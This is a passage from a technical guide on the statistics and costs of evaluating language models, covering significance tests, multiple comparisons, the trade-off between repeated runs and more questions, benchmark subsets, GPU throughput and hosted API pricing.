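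Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is far too strict a test when both models answered the same questions. For generalized accuracy, the intervals of Models A and B would stop overlapping only at a gap of about 7.4 points, while a gap of 2.5 points is enough in a paired test. If the bars show standard errors instead, the overlap rule is too lenient. Two equally good models, tested on separate questions, would have non-overlapping bars about 16% of the time. In *Comparative Confidence Intervals*, Corotto calls the overlap rule a myth because it doesn't work for any conventional type of error bar.

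Some researchers treat a gap as real if it exceeds the standard deviation across runs. The standard deviation doesn't shrink as runs are added, but the noise in each average does, so the rule gets stricter with more runs. If scores follow a bell curve, two equally good models will differ by more than one standard deviation about 48% of the time with one run each, 11% with five and 3% with ten.

The original study of GSM-Symbolic used a similar criterion to argue that models do worse when the details of familiar word problems change. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was more than one standard deviation from the average score on the altered sets. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2024), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested each model separately and found a significant difference for only four, one of which did better on the altered questions.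 They worked from overall scores, so a paired test might have found more differences. When they tested the models as a group, they found weak evidence of a decline.

A third shortcut is to trust a difference only if the two models' ranges, from worst run to best, don't overlap. If the models are equally good, the chance of no overlap is 10% with three runs each, 0.8% with five and about one in 92,000 with ten. The rule is therefore too lenient with three runs and far too strict with ten.

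Grynets and colleagues use a stricter version that requires the gap between the means to exceed the sum of the two ranges. They simulated 40,000 experiments for each of many settings and compared their rule with Welch's test, which divides the gap by its standard error. The table gives the true gap, in standard deviations across runs, that each method detects 80% of the time.

| Runs per model | Sum of ranges | Welch's test |
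|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.65 | 3.51 |
| 5 | 5.78 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 7.17 | 1.32 |

The range rule gets worse with more runs, because each extra run can widen the ranges but never narrow them. With five runs and a spread like Model A's, it needs a true gap of 4.1 points, compared with 1.5 for Welch's test. The team keeps the range rule to guard against false alarms and labels gaps that pass only Welch's test "suggestive". The simulation assumes that scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and both methods apply only to a fixed set of questions.

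Their simulation also shows that the ranking of two close models can be unreliable. When the true gap was half a standard deviation, repeating a five-run experiment reversed the ranking a third of the time. At one standard deviation, it did so about a tenth of the time.

### Tables with many models

A 5% significance test wrongly finds a difference between two equally good models one time in 20. A table of four models contains six pairs and a table of ten contains 45, and each pair has its own chance of a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time.

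The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. In that simulation, it reduced the rate of false alarms to 4.2%. The same paper compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, where accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it, though one of those three just missed the cutoff under another reasonable method. If Models A and B were two of six models in a table, even B's lead on the fixed questions would not be significant after the correction.

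Small gaps between models can be unreliable even on large benchmarks. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and the smallest was between the top two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. He had only overall scores and could not pair results by question, so three is an upper limit. On a much smaller programming benchmark, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the models in 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs, even with paired comparisons.

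Splitting a benchmark into categories creates more comparisons, each with fewer questions. *PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of routing decisions, has 322 questions but only about 26 per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of the questions, a significance test at the 1% level would reliably detect a gap within one language only if it was at least 34 points, so its developers don't rank systems by language. *Escalate on Failure* (2026), a study of coding models on local machines, at first found one model better at Rust and another at Python. The pattern disappeared in repeated runs, and the researchers decided against choosing a model by programming language.

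Developers usually print the highest score in bold, and Miller points out that they often do so without testing whether the lead is statistically significant. The highest score is partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate the model's accuracy. If ten equally accurate models each ran once, with the same run-to-run spread as Model A, the best score would on average be 1.1 points above their true accuracy. If all ten ran again, a different model would come first nine times out of ten.

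## How many runs and how many questions to pay for

An evaluator who can pay for 2,500 answers from Model A can ask 500 questions five times each or 2,500 different questions once. The standard error of the model's generalized accuracy is 1.9 points with 500 questions and 0.9 points with 2,500. New questions reduce both kinds of variance, so they would always be the better purchase if answers were the only cost. But a good new question often costs far more than an answer, and a benchmark has a limited number of questions.

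### What repetition can buy

Running Model A five times instead of once on 500 questions lowers the variance of its score from 0.203 / 500 to 0.183 / 500. One run over about 555 questions would give the same precision with about 55 extra answers instead of 2,000.

Further runs add even less. Endless repetition would leave only the question variance, so the most it can do is divide the variance of the score by

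1 + answer variance / question variance

Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. For Model A it is 1.14, so an unlimited number of runs would narrow the confidence interval by 6%.

The team measured the ceiling on their LeetCode problems, then repeated the experiment with a shorter prompt, grading 15,840 programs in all. Excluding two models with inconsistent settings, the ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, with a median of 1.34. Because interval width is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The shorter prompt gave a similar median of 1.29.

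Most of the ranking was also still uncertain after five runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 86.7%, but it kept first place only 57% of the time when the team resampled the problems and the runs. The data determined an exact rank only for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These ceilings are probably low by the standards of other tests, because the temperature was low and each model solved most problems either every time or never. Zhou and colleagues expect a higher ceiling at temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0, or with more problems of medium difficulty. In Miller's textbook case, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the ceiling is 3. Compared with one run, two runs then cut the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half.

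### The best number of runs

Suppose the budget has to cover the questions as well as the answers. With K runs, each question costs its own price plus K answers, and the budget divided by that sum is the number of questions. Putting this into the formula for the variance of a score gives

variance × budget = (question variance + answer variance / K) × (cost per question + K × cost per answer)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives four terms, two of which do not depend on K. Of the other two, K × question variance × cost per answer grows with K, and answer variance × cost per question / K shrinks. Their product is the same for every K, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That gives Zhou's formula:

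best K = √((answer variance × cost per question) / (question variance × cost per answer))

On the LeetCode problems, the best K passes 1 when a question costs as much as about 3.5 answers, and it reaches 5 when a question costs as much as 73 to 88 answers, depending on how the models are averaged. Because the number of runs must be whole, two runs beat one only if the square of the best K is above 2, which happens when a question costs as much as about seven answers.

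The cost per question is the cost of getting one more usable question. Questions already in the benchmark cost nothing extra to get, so it makes sense to ask all of them once before repeating any. After that, someone has to write and check new ones, which may not be possible. The 2026 AIME, for example, has a fixed set of 30 problems.

The exact number of runs matters little. Suppose five runs are best when each question costs as much as 88 answers. If questions were ten times more expensive, the best number would be about 16, but using five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they were ten times cheaper, the best number would be 1.6, and using five would widen it by 9%. Real costs vary between questions and models, and Zhou and colleagues describe the formula as illustrative.

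### Small benchmarks and comparisons

Hochlehnert and colleagues advise many more runs, at least ten on small benchmarks such as AIME. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) used 50 runs on AIME 2025, 64 on HMMT (another mathematics contest), and five on everything else.

Most of the disagreement comes from differing goals. Running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B ten times on AIME 2024, instead of once, reduces the standard error of its accuracy on those 30 problems from 4.8 points to 1.5. The standard error of its accuracy on problems of that kind in general falls only from 8.3 points to 6.9, and no number of runs would bring it below 6.7. Ten runs are therefore worth the compute for estimating accuracy on these 30 problems, but not for estimating accuracy on similar problems. Ten is not a threshold, because the standard error from run-to-run variation falls smoothly, in inverse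 proportion to the square root of the number of runs.

Extra runs are also more useful for comparing two models than for scoring one. When we pair Models A and B by question, the question variance falls from 0.178 for Model A alone to 0.070 for the gap, while the answer variance doubles from 0.025 to 0.050. Unlimited runs would therefore reduce the variance of Model A's own score by a factor of 1.14 and that of the gap by a factor of 1.71. Four extra runs of each model reduce the variance of the gap as much as about 250 extra questions would, compared with 55 for Model A's own score.

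This is why Zhou's low ceiling and Wang's finding that averaging makes paired comparisons much more precise can both be right. Zhou's ceiling applies to one model's score at a low temperature, while Wang's finding applies to gaps between models, mostly at higher temperatures. Averaging helps most when the models are closely related. For two training runs that started from the same model, Wang found that the choice of questions contributed about a sixth as much standard error on SWE-bench Verified as randomness in the answers. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the gap from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

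The next table shows how much the interval narrows as runs are added on the same questions. The last row assumes an answer variance four times the question variance, which is at the low end of what Wang typically found for pairs of models on MATH500.

| Case | Answer variance / question variance | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's score | 0.14 | 3% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
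| Median model of Zhou and colleagues | 0.34 | 7% | 11% | 12% | 14% |
| Gap between Models A and B | 0.71 | 11% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| Miller's evenly spread questions | 2 | 18% | 32% | 37% | 42% |
| Pair of models on MATH500 | 4 | 23% | 40% | 47% | 55% |

The best number of runs changes in the same way. If a new question cost as much as 50 answers, the formula would give 2.6 runs for Model A's score and 4.2 runs of each model for the gap.

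### What two runs can tell

An evaluator needs both variances to use any of these formulas, and a single run cannot separate them. With one grade per question, a question the model always gets right looks the same as one it got right by chance.

Two runs are enough to tell the variances apart. If the model answers a question correctly with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice that question's answer variance. We can therefore estimate the average answer variance as half the share of questions on which the two runs disagree. Two runs of Model A would disagree on about 25 of the 500 questions, which gives 25 / 500 / 2 = 0.025. That count, and so the estimate, would typically be off by about 20%, or five questions.

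Zhou and colleagues conclude that on their benchmark this is the main reason to repeat runs. They tested such pilots by estimating the ceiling from two or three runs on half the problems and comparing the estimate with the ceiling on the other half. The estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average. Using all five runs on both halves still left an error of 0.16, because the two halves contained different problems. These errors are large next to a typical ceiling of 1.34, so a pilot can show whether more runs are worth considering but can't measure the ceiling precisely.

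In a pilot comparing two models, the differences between their average grades on each question still contain some luck, which makes the question variance look too large. With two runs of each model, the differences between Models A and B would have a variance of 0.095, and the evaluator would have to subtract 0.025 for luck to get the true 0.070. When Wang skipped this correction on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimate was off by about 70% however many questions he used.

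The second run need not cover every question. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) aimed to estimate the average result of five runs on each of 880 programming tasks, using only 1,100 of the 4,400 planned results. They ran every task once and then repeated 220 tasks chosen at random.

One run per task may already give the exact average, but the evaluator can't tell from those results alone, because a model that passes the same half of the tasks every time produces the same kind of data as one with an even chance on every task. Repeating some tasks helps distinguish the two cases, and if few of the repeated runs disagree, a narrower interval is justified. On the benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 results at random for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals' guarantee covers only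 the planned runs on those 880 tasks, not new tasks.

### Choosing repeats as the results come in

Some methods decide on repeats during the test. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, propose adding runs until the score settles. After each run, the evaluator calculates a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the average of a second, equally large batch of runs should fall:

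mean ± t × standard deviation across runs × √(2 / number of runs)

Here t is a multiplier that falls from 12.7 with two runs to about 2 with many runs. The evaluator stops adding runs when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as one percentage point.

The three tried this on six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to 30 runs on two sets of compass-direction questions. On the set of 5,760 questions, all but one model needed four runs or fewer at default settings. On the set of 100 questions, two models' scores had not settled after 30 runs. At temperature zero with a fixed seed, three runs were usually enough.

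The interval uses only the spread between runs, so it measures how closely the score would repeat on the same questions. Model A would need about 18 runs to pass the one-point test, and the standard error of its generalized accuracy would still be 1.9 points. The rule can also stop too early by chance, because two runs of Model A would get exactly the same score about 8% of the time, making the standard deviation zero. Requiring at least four or five runs would mostly prevent this.

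The method suits questions about a fixed test. Blackwell and colleagues also ran the 100 questions on GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through Microsoft and 90 times through OpenAI. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a statistically significant difference that one run on each would almost certainly not have detected.

Stopping rules could save the most compute on large test suites. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which takes a Bayesian approach, notes that evaluators now routinely test models on hundreds of tasks, each with hundreds or thousands of items. It asks whether they use more compute than they need to support their conclusions.

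Another approach is to repeat some questions more than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests first sampling a few answers to every question, then dividing the remaining answers among the questions in proportion to each one's standard deviation. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. On the imaginary benchmark that matches Model A, it would ideally give every repeat to the 50 uncertain questions and none to the 450 stable ones.

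This method can go wrong when the first sample is very small. After two answers, half of the 50 uncertain questions would look stable and get no more attempts. The average can also be biased. If the model gets a question right nine times in ten, its first two answers will both be right 81% of the time, and the question will then get no further attempts and count as 100%. Its recorded accuracy would average about 97% instead of 90%. Choosing the repeats at random before seeing any results, as Cheng and colleagues do, avoids this bias, as does taking the standard deviations from an earlier test.

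For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, grading by the probability the model assigns to the correct option is cheaper than any of these, because one pass gives the average score of unlimited runs. The evaluator needs access to the model's probabilities.

### Paying for fewer questions

When running a whole benchmark would exceed the budget, the evaluator can use a subset of its questions. The simplest choice is a random subset, and the formulas for the standard error then apply with the smaller number of questions.

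If the questions come in groups, a subset should draw on as many groups as possible. Qiu uses a standard formula from survey sampling, which says that taking m questions from each source multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. With ten questions per source and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so 500 questions are worth about 91 independent ones.

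Several methods select questions meant to be more informative than a random sample. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested four of them using published results for hundreds of models. They measured how far apart two models' scores on the full benchmark had to be for the subset to rank the models in the same order at least 80% of the time. With ten questions, no method met this standard for gaps below 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro or 6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, and most needed much larger gaps. With about 250 questions, random selection did about as well as the other methods, and all of them could order models 2 points apart.

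If the true gap between two models is about two points, 250 questions are enough to put them in the right order 80% of the time. This is an easier standard than statistical significance. It requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while the minimum detectable difference is 2.80 standard errors, or roughly 6 or 7 points with 250 questions.

Subsets of questions work worst for comparing models with similar scores, which are the comparisons people care about most. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with eight billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method needed a gap of at least 5 points to tell two models apart, and 51% of the pairs were closer than that. Even with 1,000 questions, 21% of the pairs were too close for most methods to tell apart.

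The saving is more attractive for agents, because they use tools and take many steps per task. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) reports a median cost of $163 for one run over 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks. He proposes keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since a task that all agents pass or all agents fail doesn't help rank them. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Across eight benchmarks, the best selection method in each test ranked the agents in nearly the original order, with rank correlations of at least 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match.

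The subsets predicted agents' full scores less reliably than their rankings. The share of the variation in full scores that a subset could predict fell from 90% to 65% when the agents used unfamiliar supporting software, and to 54% in another test. A subset of this kind can therefore replace the full benchmark for ranking agents but not for reporting their accuracy. The method also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and one benchmark, SciCode, had only four.

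Tasks of medium difficulty may also be the noisiest. A 50% pass rate can mean that half the agents always solve a task, which separates them well, or that every agent solves it half the time, which does little to separate them. Most of the benchmarks in Ndzomga's study recorded only one attempt per task, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases. An evaluator who keeps half the tasks would do well to spend part of the savings on a second run.

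### Choosing a design

An evaluator who only needs results for a fixed set, perhaps to check a host or a software update, can ignore the question variance. To detect a given gap 80% of the time, the number of runs of each model is

K = 2.80² × (answer variance of A + answer variance of B) / (number of questions × gap²)

For a gap of one point between Models A and B on their 500 questions, this gives eight runs each.

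For claims about questions of that kind in general, it is best to ask every question once, or as many as the budget allows, spread over as many sources as possible. Running at least a few hundred of them a second time, at the temperature planned for the full test, then gives the two variances. The next step is to calculate the smallest gap that could be detected with unlimited runs, which for Models A and B is 2.80 × 1.18, or 3.3 points. If the gap that matters is smaller than that, more runs can't help and the money should go to more questions.

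When more runs can help, these numbers are reasonable starting points:

| Questions | Purpose | Runs, temperature near 0 | Runs, temperature 0.6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | Score or comparison on these questions | 3 to 5 | 10 or more |
| A few hundred to 1,000 | One model's accuracy on questions like these | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| A few hundred to 1,000 | Which of two models is better on questions like these | 2 or 3 | 5 to 10 |
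| Several thousand | Either | 1, plus a second on a random subset | 1, plus a second on a random subset |

The pilot results should take precedence over the table where they disagree. Reasoning models' results can vary almost as much at temperature zero as with sampling, and if two runs differ that much, the last column is the better guide.

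## What sets the time and cost of an evaluation

The cost of an evaluation depends largely on how much text the model generates, and each extra run adds more. If an evaluator runs Model A five times on 500 questions and each answer takes 5,000 tokens, the model generates 12.5 million tokens. Depending on the set-up, this can take less than two hours or more than three days, and cost $3 or $600.

The 5,000 tokens are an assumption, and real answers vary widely. The figure is fairly low for a reasoning model and high for an ordinary one. In *Reasoning Shift*, average reasoning length on GPQA Diamond ranged from 3,638 tokens per question for Gemma 4 31B to 12,927 for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems, five models averaged between 9,240 and 29,615 tokens. On MATH500, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 8,003 tokens of reasoning per problem, but with reasoning switched off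 its whole answer took 1,664.

### Prefill, decoding and batching

On local hardware, the time an evaluation takes is the number of tokens to generate divided by throughput:

time = tokens / tokens per second

A GPU handles each question in two phases. During prefill it processes the prompt and can work on all its tokens at once. During decoding it writes the answer one token at a time, and it has to read the model's weights from memory for every token. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Nvidia's H100 can read a little over 3,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read those weights roughly 200 times a second. This limits a single answer to roughly 200 tokens per second, however fast the chip calculates, unless it uses a technique such as speculative decoding.

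Decoding takes most of the time on most benchmarks, because the prompts are short. In the tests for *Don't Pass@k*, prompts made up only 1.2% of all tokens. Questions about long documents are the main exception.

Batching raises throughput because a GPU can use one reading of the weights for many answers. *InferenceBench* (2026), a test in which AI agents try to speed up a language-model server, compared vLLM with a simple PyTorch server, using a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on an H100. On its default settings, vLLM completed 49 times as many requests per second when handling up to 64 requests at a time, but wrote each token only 2.25 times as fast when handling one. Two hours of automated search over vLLM's settings raised the single-request speedup to about 15 times but left the speedup with up to 64 requests at 47 times, no better than the defaults. An evaluator with a long queue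 of questions may therefore gain little from tuning.

Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured what happens as a server gets busier. He ran Llama 3.1 8B on one H100, sent it 512-token prompts, and had it generate 256 tokens for each. The table shows five of his seven load levels. The middle three throughput figures are calculated from his costs, which assume $6.98 per GPU-hour.

| Requests per second | Tokens per second | Median wait for the first token | Time per token (99th percentile) | Cost per million output tokens |
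|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 0.04 s | 7 ms | $7.60 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 0.05 s | 12 ms | $0.79 |
| 25 | 5,300 | 0.11 s | 38 ms | $0.37 |
| 50 | 6,100 | 0.42 s | 71 ms | $0.32 |
| 200 | 6,238 | 3.7 s | 77 ms | $0.31 |

At one request per second, the server produced 255 tokens per second, limited by the low request rate. At 200 requests per second, it produced 24 times as many tokens per second, but the slowest answers took 11 times as long per token. Above about 50 requests per second, the GPU was at capacity, and additional requests mostly waited longer.

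Those waits matter to a company that runs a chatbot. Patil calculates that limiting the wait for the first token to 0.3 seconds, and also limiting the time per token, would raise the cost by 13% to 91%, depending on the model. An evaluator doesn't need any particular answer quickly and can queue the whole benchmark at the start, which keeps the GPU near the bottom of the table until the queue runs out.

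At the end of a run, a few long answers may keep a GPU running nearly idle. *Don't Pass@k* allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens, which take about 14 minutes to generate at 40 tokens per second. An evaluator who finishes each run before starting the next has this delay at the end of every run. Putting all five runs into one queue limits the delay to the end of the last run.

Memory limits the size of a batch. While a GPU generates an answer, it stores intermediate values for every token so far, so that it does not have to process the whole text again at each step. In Llama 3.1 8B these values take about 0.13 megabytes per token, or 0.7 gigabytes for an answer of 5,000 tokens and nearly 4 gigabytes for one of 30,000. Patil's H100 had 96 gigabytes of memory, and the weights took 16. The remaining 80 could hold the values for about 120 finished answers of 5,000 tokens, or about 20 of 30,000.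 Reasoning models tend to write long answers, so their throughput will often be lower than his tests with 256-token answers suggest.

A model's size is a poor guide to its speed. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion weights but uses only about three billion for each token, and it peaked at 5,319 tokens per second, close to the much smaller Llama. With 8-bit weights, it reached 9,271 tokens per second, compared with Llama's 8,155. Whether an 8-bit format increases speed depends on the hardware, and on Nvidia's older A100 it made Llama slower. The format can also change the model's answers, so an evaluator who uses it to save money is strictly testing a different version of the model. Making results exactly repeatable usually makes evaluation somewhat slower.

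### The price of a GPU-hour

Jungo and An (2026), in *The Price of Reasoning*, estimate the cost of owning a GPU with a formula from Zhuang and colleagues:

cost per GPU-hour = depreciation + power + maintenance

Suppose a GPU costs $30,000, lasts four years and is busy 80% of the time. The purchase price comes to $1.07 per busy hour. If the GPU draws 0.7 kilowatts, cooling and other overheads add 30%, and electricity costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, power adds 11 cents. Maintenance at 5% of the purchase price per year adds another 21 cents, for a total of $1.39. If the GPU is busy only 20% of the time, the total rises to $5.25, because most of the cost is the purchase price, which the owner pays whether or not the GPU is working.

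Published hourly figures vary just as much. Jungo and An use $0.79 per hour. The Lenovo server mentioned earlier works out at $2.85 per GPU-hour. Patil uses $6.98, Microsoft's list price for renting an H100 by the hour, and puts long-term or interruptible rentals at 30% to 70% of list price, or roughly $2 to $5. Two evaluators who use the same number of GPU-hours can therefore report costs that differ by a factor of about nine. GPU-hours and the hourly price are more useful reported separately than as a single total cost.

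Dividing the hourly price by the tokens produced in an hour gives the cost per token:

cost per million tokens = price per GPU-hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

At $2 per hour and 2,000 tokens per second, a million tokens cost 28 cents. Many estimates are too low because they use the GPU's peak speed. Patil found that over 90% of the more than 15 public cost calculators he examined ask only for the model and the number of tokens, so they ignore idle time. At one request per second, his actual costs were 17.5 to 36.3 times those calculated from peak speed. A Mixtral model on two H100s cost $15.25 per million tokens at that load and $0.87 at 25 requests per second.

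Someone who rents a GPU for one evaluation and then returns it avoids most of this idle time. The rest comes from downloading the model, loading it and fixing whatever doesn't work, which can take a while because the software libraries often conflict. In *InferenceBench*, 18 of the agents' 180 attempts ended with a server that failed. Half an hour of set-up on a $2-an-hour GPU costs a dollar, but it adds nearly 30% to the cost of a 1.7-hour job. Rented machines may also come with more GPUs than the job needs. Patil's machine had two, and his $6.98 leaves out the cost of the second.

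An evaluation can cost little with small models and full batches. Jungo and An had two Qwen models, with four and nine billion weights, translate a test set of about 18,100 legal sentence pairs. The nine-billion-weight model wrote 1.05 million tokens for 9 cents without reasoning, and 20.67 million tokens for $1.03 with reasoning. Versions that Jungo and An had trained to reason got similar or slightly better scores with 6.27 million tokens, for 28 cents.

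### What 192,000 answers cost

*Don't Pass@k* ran 20 model configurations 80 times each on four mathematics benchmarks of 30 problems each, producing the 192,000 answers mentioned earlier. The runs took 7,445 GPU-hours and generated 2.93 billion output tokens, or about 109 tokens per second per GPU.

That is slow for an H200, a faster relative of the H100. The team ran the models through vLLM but with a batch size of one, so each GPU generated one answer at a time. At $2 per GPU-hour, the project would cost about $14,900, or $5 per million tokens. If batching had raised the average to 2,000 tokens per second, the project would have taken about 406 GPU-hours and cost roughly $800. Generating one answer at a time does keep batch size from affecting the rounding.

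Compute time varied far more between models than between benchmarks. The benchmarks took from 1,651 to 2,217 GPU-hours each. Among the models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on its lowest reasoning setting took 18 seconds per answer, while LIMO-v2, a model trained for long reasoning, took 335. Eighty runs of LIMO-v2 used as many GPU-hours as about 1,500 runs of gpt-oss-20b would have.

The team also simulated how many runs it takes to rank two models with similar accuracy. On 30 fixed questions, with true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1%, ranking the models correctly about 95% of the time took 199 runs of each. With real models at 140 seconds per answer, that many runs would use about 460 GPU-hours, or more than $900 at $2 per GPU-hour.

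### What a provider charges

With hosted inference, the evaluator pays for tokens and the provider worries about idle GPUs:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Output includes hidden reasoning. OpenAI adds a third term for cached input, the prompt text that its servers can reuse.

Sending questions one at a time costs the same per token as sending them by the hundred, which is the biggest difference from a rented GPU. The price depends instead on how long the customer will wait. Batch processing, in which the evaluator submits a large file of requests and collects the answers later, costs half the normal price at both Anthropic, according to its *Pricing* page, and OpenAI. OpenAI also sells several speeds in between and above, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the discounts and surcharges. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest model, they give these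 prices for 12.5 million output tokens as of November 2026:

| Service | Price compared with standard | 12.5 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | 50% | $250 |
| Background, within 8 hours | 60% | $300 |
| Background, within 2 hours | 70% | $350 |
| Standard | 100% | $500 |
| Fast | 200% | $1,000 |
| Ultrafast (until February 2027) | 300% | $1,500 |

Caching would save little in our example. If each question has 200 tokens, the five runs send only half a million input tokens, which cost $4 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Caching saves much more when prompts are long. If a test has 100 questions, each about a different set of documents 100,000 tokens long, five runs send 50 million input tokens, which cost $200 with Claude Opus 5.5. Caching reduces this to $58. Storing the documents during the first run costs $50, at 1.25 times the normal price, and reading them back in the other four runs costs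 $8, at a twentieth of the normal price. The cheaper kind of storage lasts five minutes, so the evaluator has to ask each question five times in quick succession instead of finishing one run before starting the next.

Caching can also change the best number of runs. If the answers in that test take 500 tokens, each repeat costs 3 cents, while a new question costs as much as 16 repeats, plus the cost of its first answer. With the variances of Zhou's median model, the formula then gives 2.3 runs. Without caching, a repeat would cost as much as a new question, and one run would be best.

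Some surcharges are easy to miss. OpenAI doubles the input price and raises the output price by 50% for an entire GPT-6 Astra request if the prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States.

The bill is also uncertain until the answers arrive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens per request, which cost $6.40 at $50 per million. If all 2,500 of our answers were that long, the bill would be $16,000 instead of $625. An evaluator can set a lower limit, but one that is too low cuts answers off and lowers the score.

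A small pilot gives a better forecast. If single answers vary in cost as much as those in *ReasonBENCH* seem to, a pilot of 50 answers would estimate the average cost to within about 8% to 18%. The pilot has to use the same prompts as the full test, because in *Reasoning Shift*, adding irrelevant text or a second problem to a prompt shortened the models' reasoning by as much as 74%.

### How long a hosted run takes

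Suppose a provider's model generates 50 tokens per second, so a 5,000-token answer takes 100 seconds. Our 2,500 answers would take 69 hours one at a time, but 83 minutes with 50 requests in progress at any moment. The provider's servers batch the requests, so the evaluator only has to keep enough of them open.

Providers limit each customer's rate of use. Anthropic has three customer tiers, Start, Build and Scale, each with higher limits than the last. A hypothetical limit of 100,000 output tokens per minute would lengthen the 83-minute run to 125 minutes, and opening more connections would not help. The running time therefore depends on whichever is more restrictive, the number of parallel requests or the rate limit. Waiting in the provider's queue can add to it at busy times.

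If the provider refuses a request because the customer has reached a limit, the evaluation software waits and tries again, which normally adds time but no charge. If the connection breaks during a long answer, the evaluator may have to pay for the tokens already generated and then for a complete new answer.

Retries can also distort the score. Retrying after a server error is usually harmless, but retrying because an answer was empty or had no readable number gives the model a second chance on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. Leaving out failed requests can distort the score too, because long answers are more likely to time out and tend to come from the hardest questions.

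### The 12.5 million tokens both ways

For the local calculation, assume that Model A has open weights, fits on one GPU that rents for $2 per hour, and reaches 2,000 tokens per second with a full batch. That speed is about a third of Patil's peak, to allow for longer answers or a larger model. The 12.5 million tokens then take 6,250 seconds, or 1.7 hours, and cost about $3.50.

If the evaluator sends one question at a time and the model writes 40 tokens per second, the same work takes 87 hours and costs about $174. At Patil's rental price of $6.98 per hour, this run would cost $606 and the faster run $12.

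The figures for hosted models assume 200 input tokens per question. Anthropic's prices date from October 2026, shortly before it released Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's prices date from autumn 2026, and the GPT-6 Luna price comes from an OpenAI price list. The Kimi K2 Thinking price comes from *Reasoning Shift*.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Standard | Batch, at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
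| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $630 | $315 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $504 | $252 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $252 | $126 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $126 | $63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $63 | $32 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $0.60 / $2.50 | $32 | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $6.30 | $3.15 |

The cheapest hosted model costs about the same as the well-run local GPU, and the most expensive costs 180 times as much. But these are different models, and a model small enough for one GPU is not a substitute for Claude Fable. Studies that ran the same model both locally and through a hosted service are a better guide to which is cheaper.

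The table also assumes that every model writes 5,000 tokens per answer. On GPQA Diamond, Gemini 3 Flash Preview wrote about three and a half times as much reasoning as Gemma 4 31B, so a model with a lower price per token can cost more to evaluate.

A GPU that costs $2 per hour must produce 56 tokens per second to match a hosted price of $10 per million tokens, and about 1,100 to match a price of $0.50. Almost any batching is enough to reach 56 tokens per second, but reaching 1,100 requires keeping the GPU well filled with requests.

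### Grading

A program can mark a multiple-choice or numerical answer at almost no cost. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions partly for this reason. Answers to IMOAnswerBench can be mathematical expressions that are correct in more than one form, so *Reasoning Shift* used a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to grade them, which added to the cost.

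Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 grades our 2,500 answers. For each answer, it reads 1,500 tokens (the question, the final answer, the correct answer and the grading instructions) and writes 500. This costs $15 for input and $25 for output, a total of $40, or $20 in a batch. If the grader also reads the 5,000 tokens of reasoning behind each answer, that adds $50 at the standard price. The $40 is small compared with the $504 bill for GPT-6.2 Astra's answers, but more than ten times the $3.50 cost of producing the answers on the local GPU.

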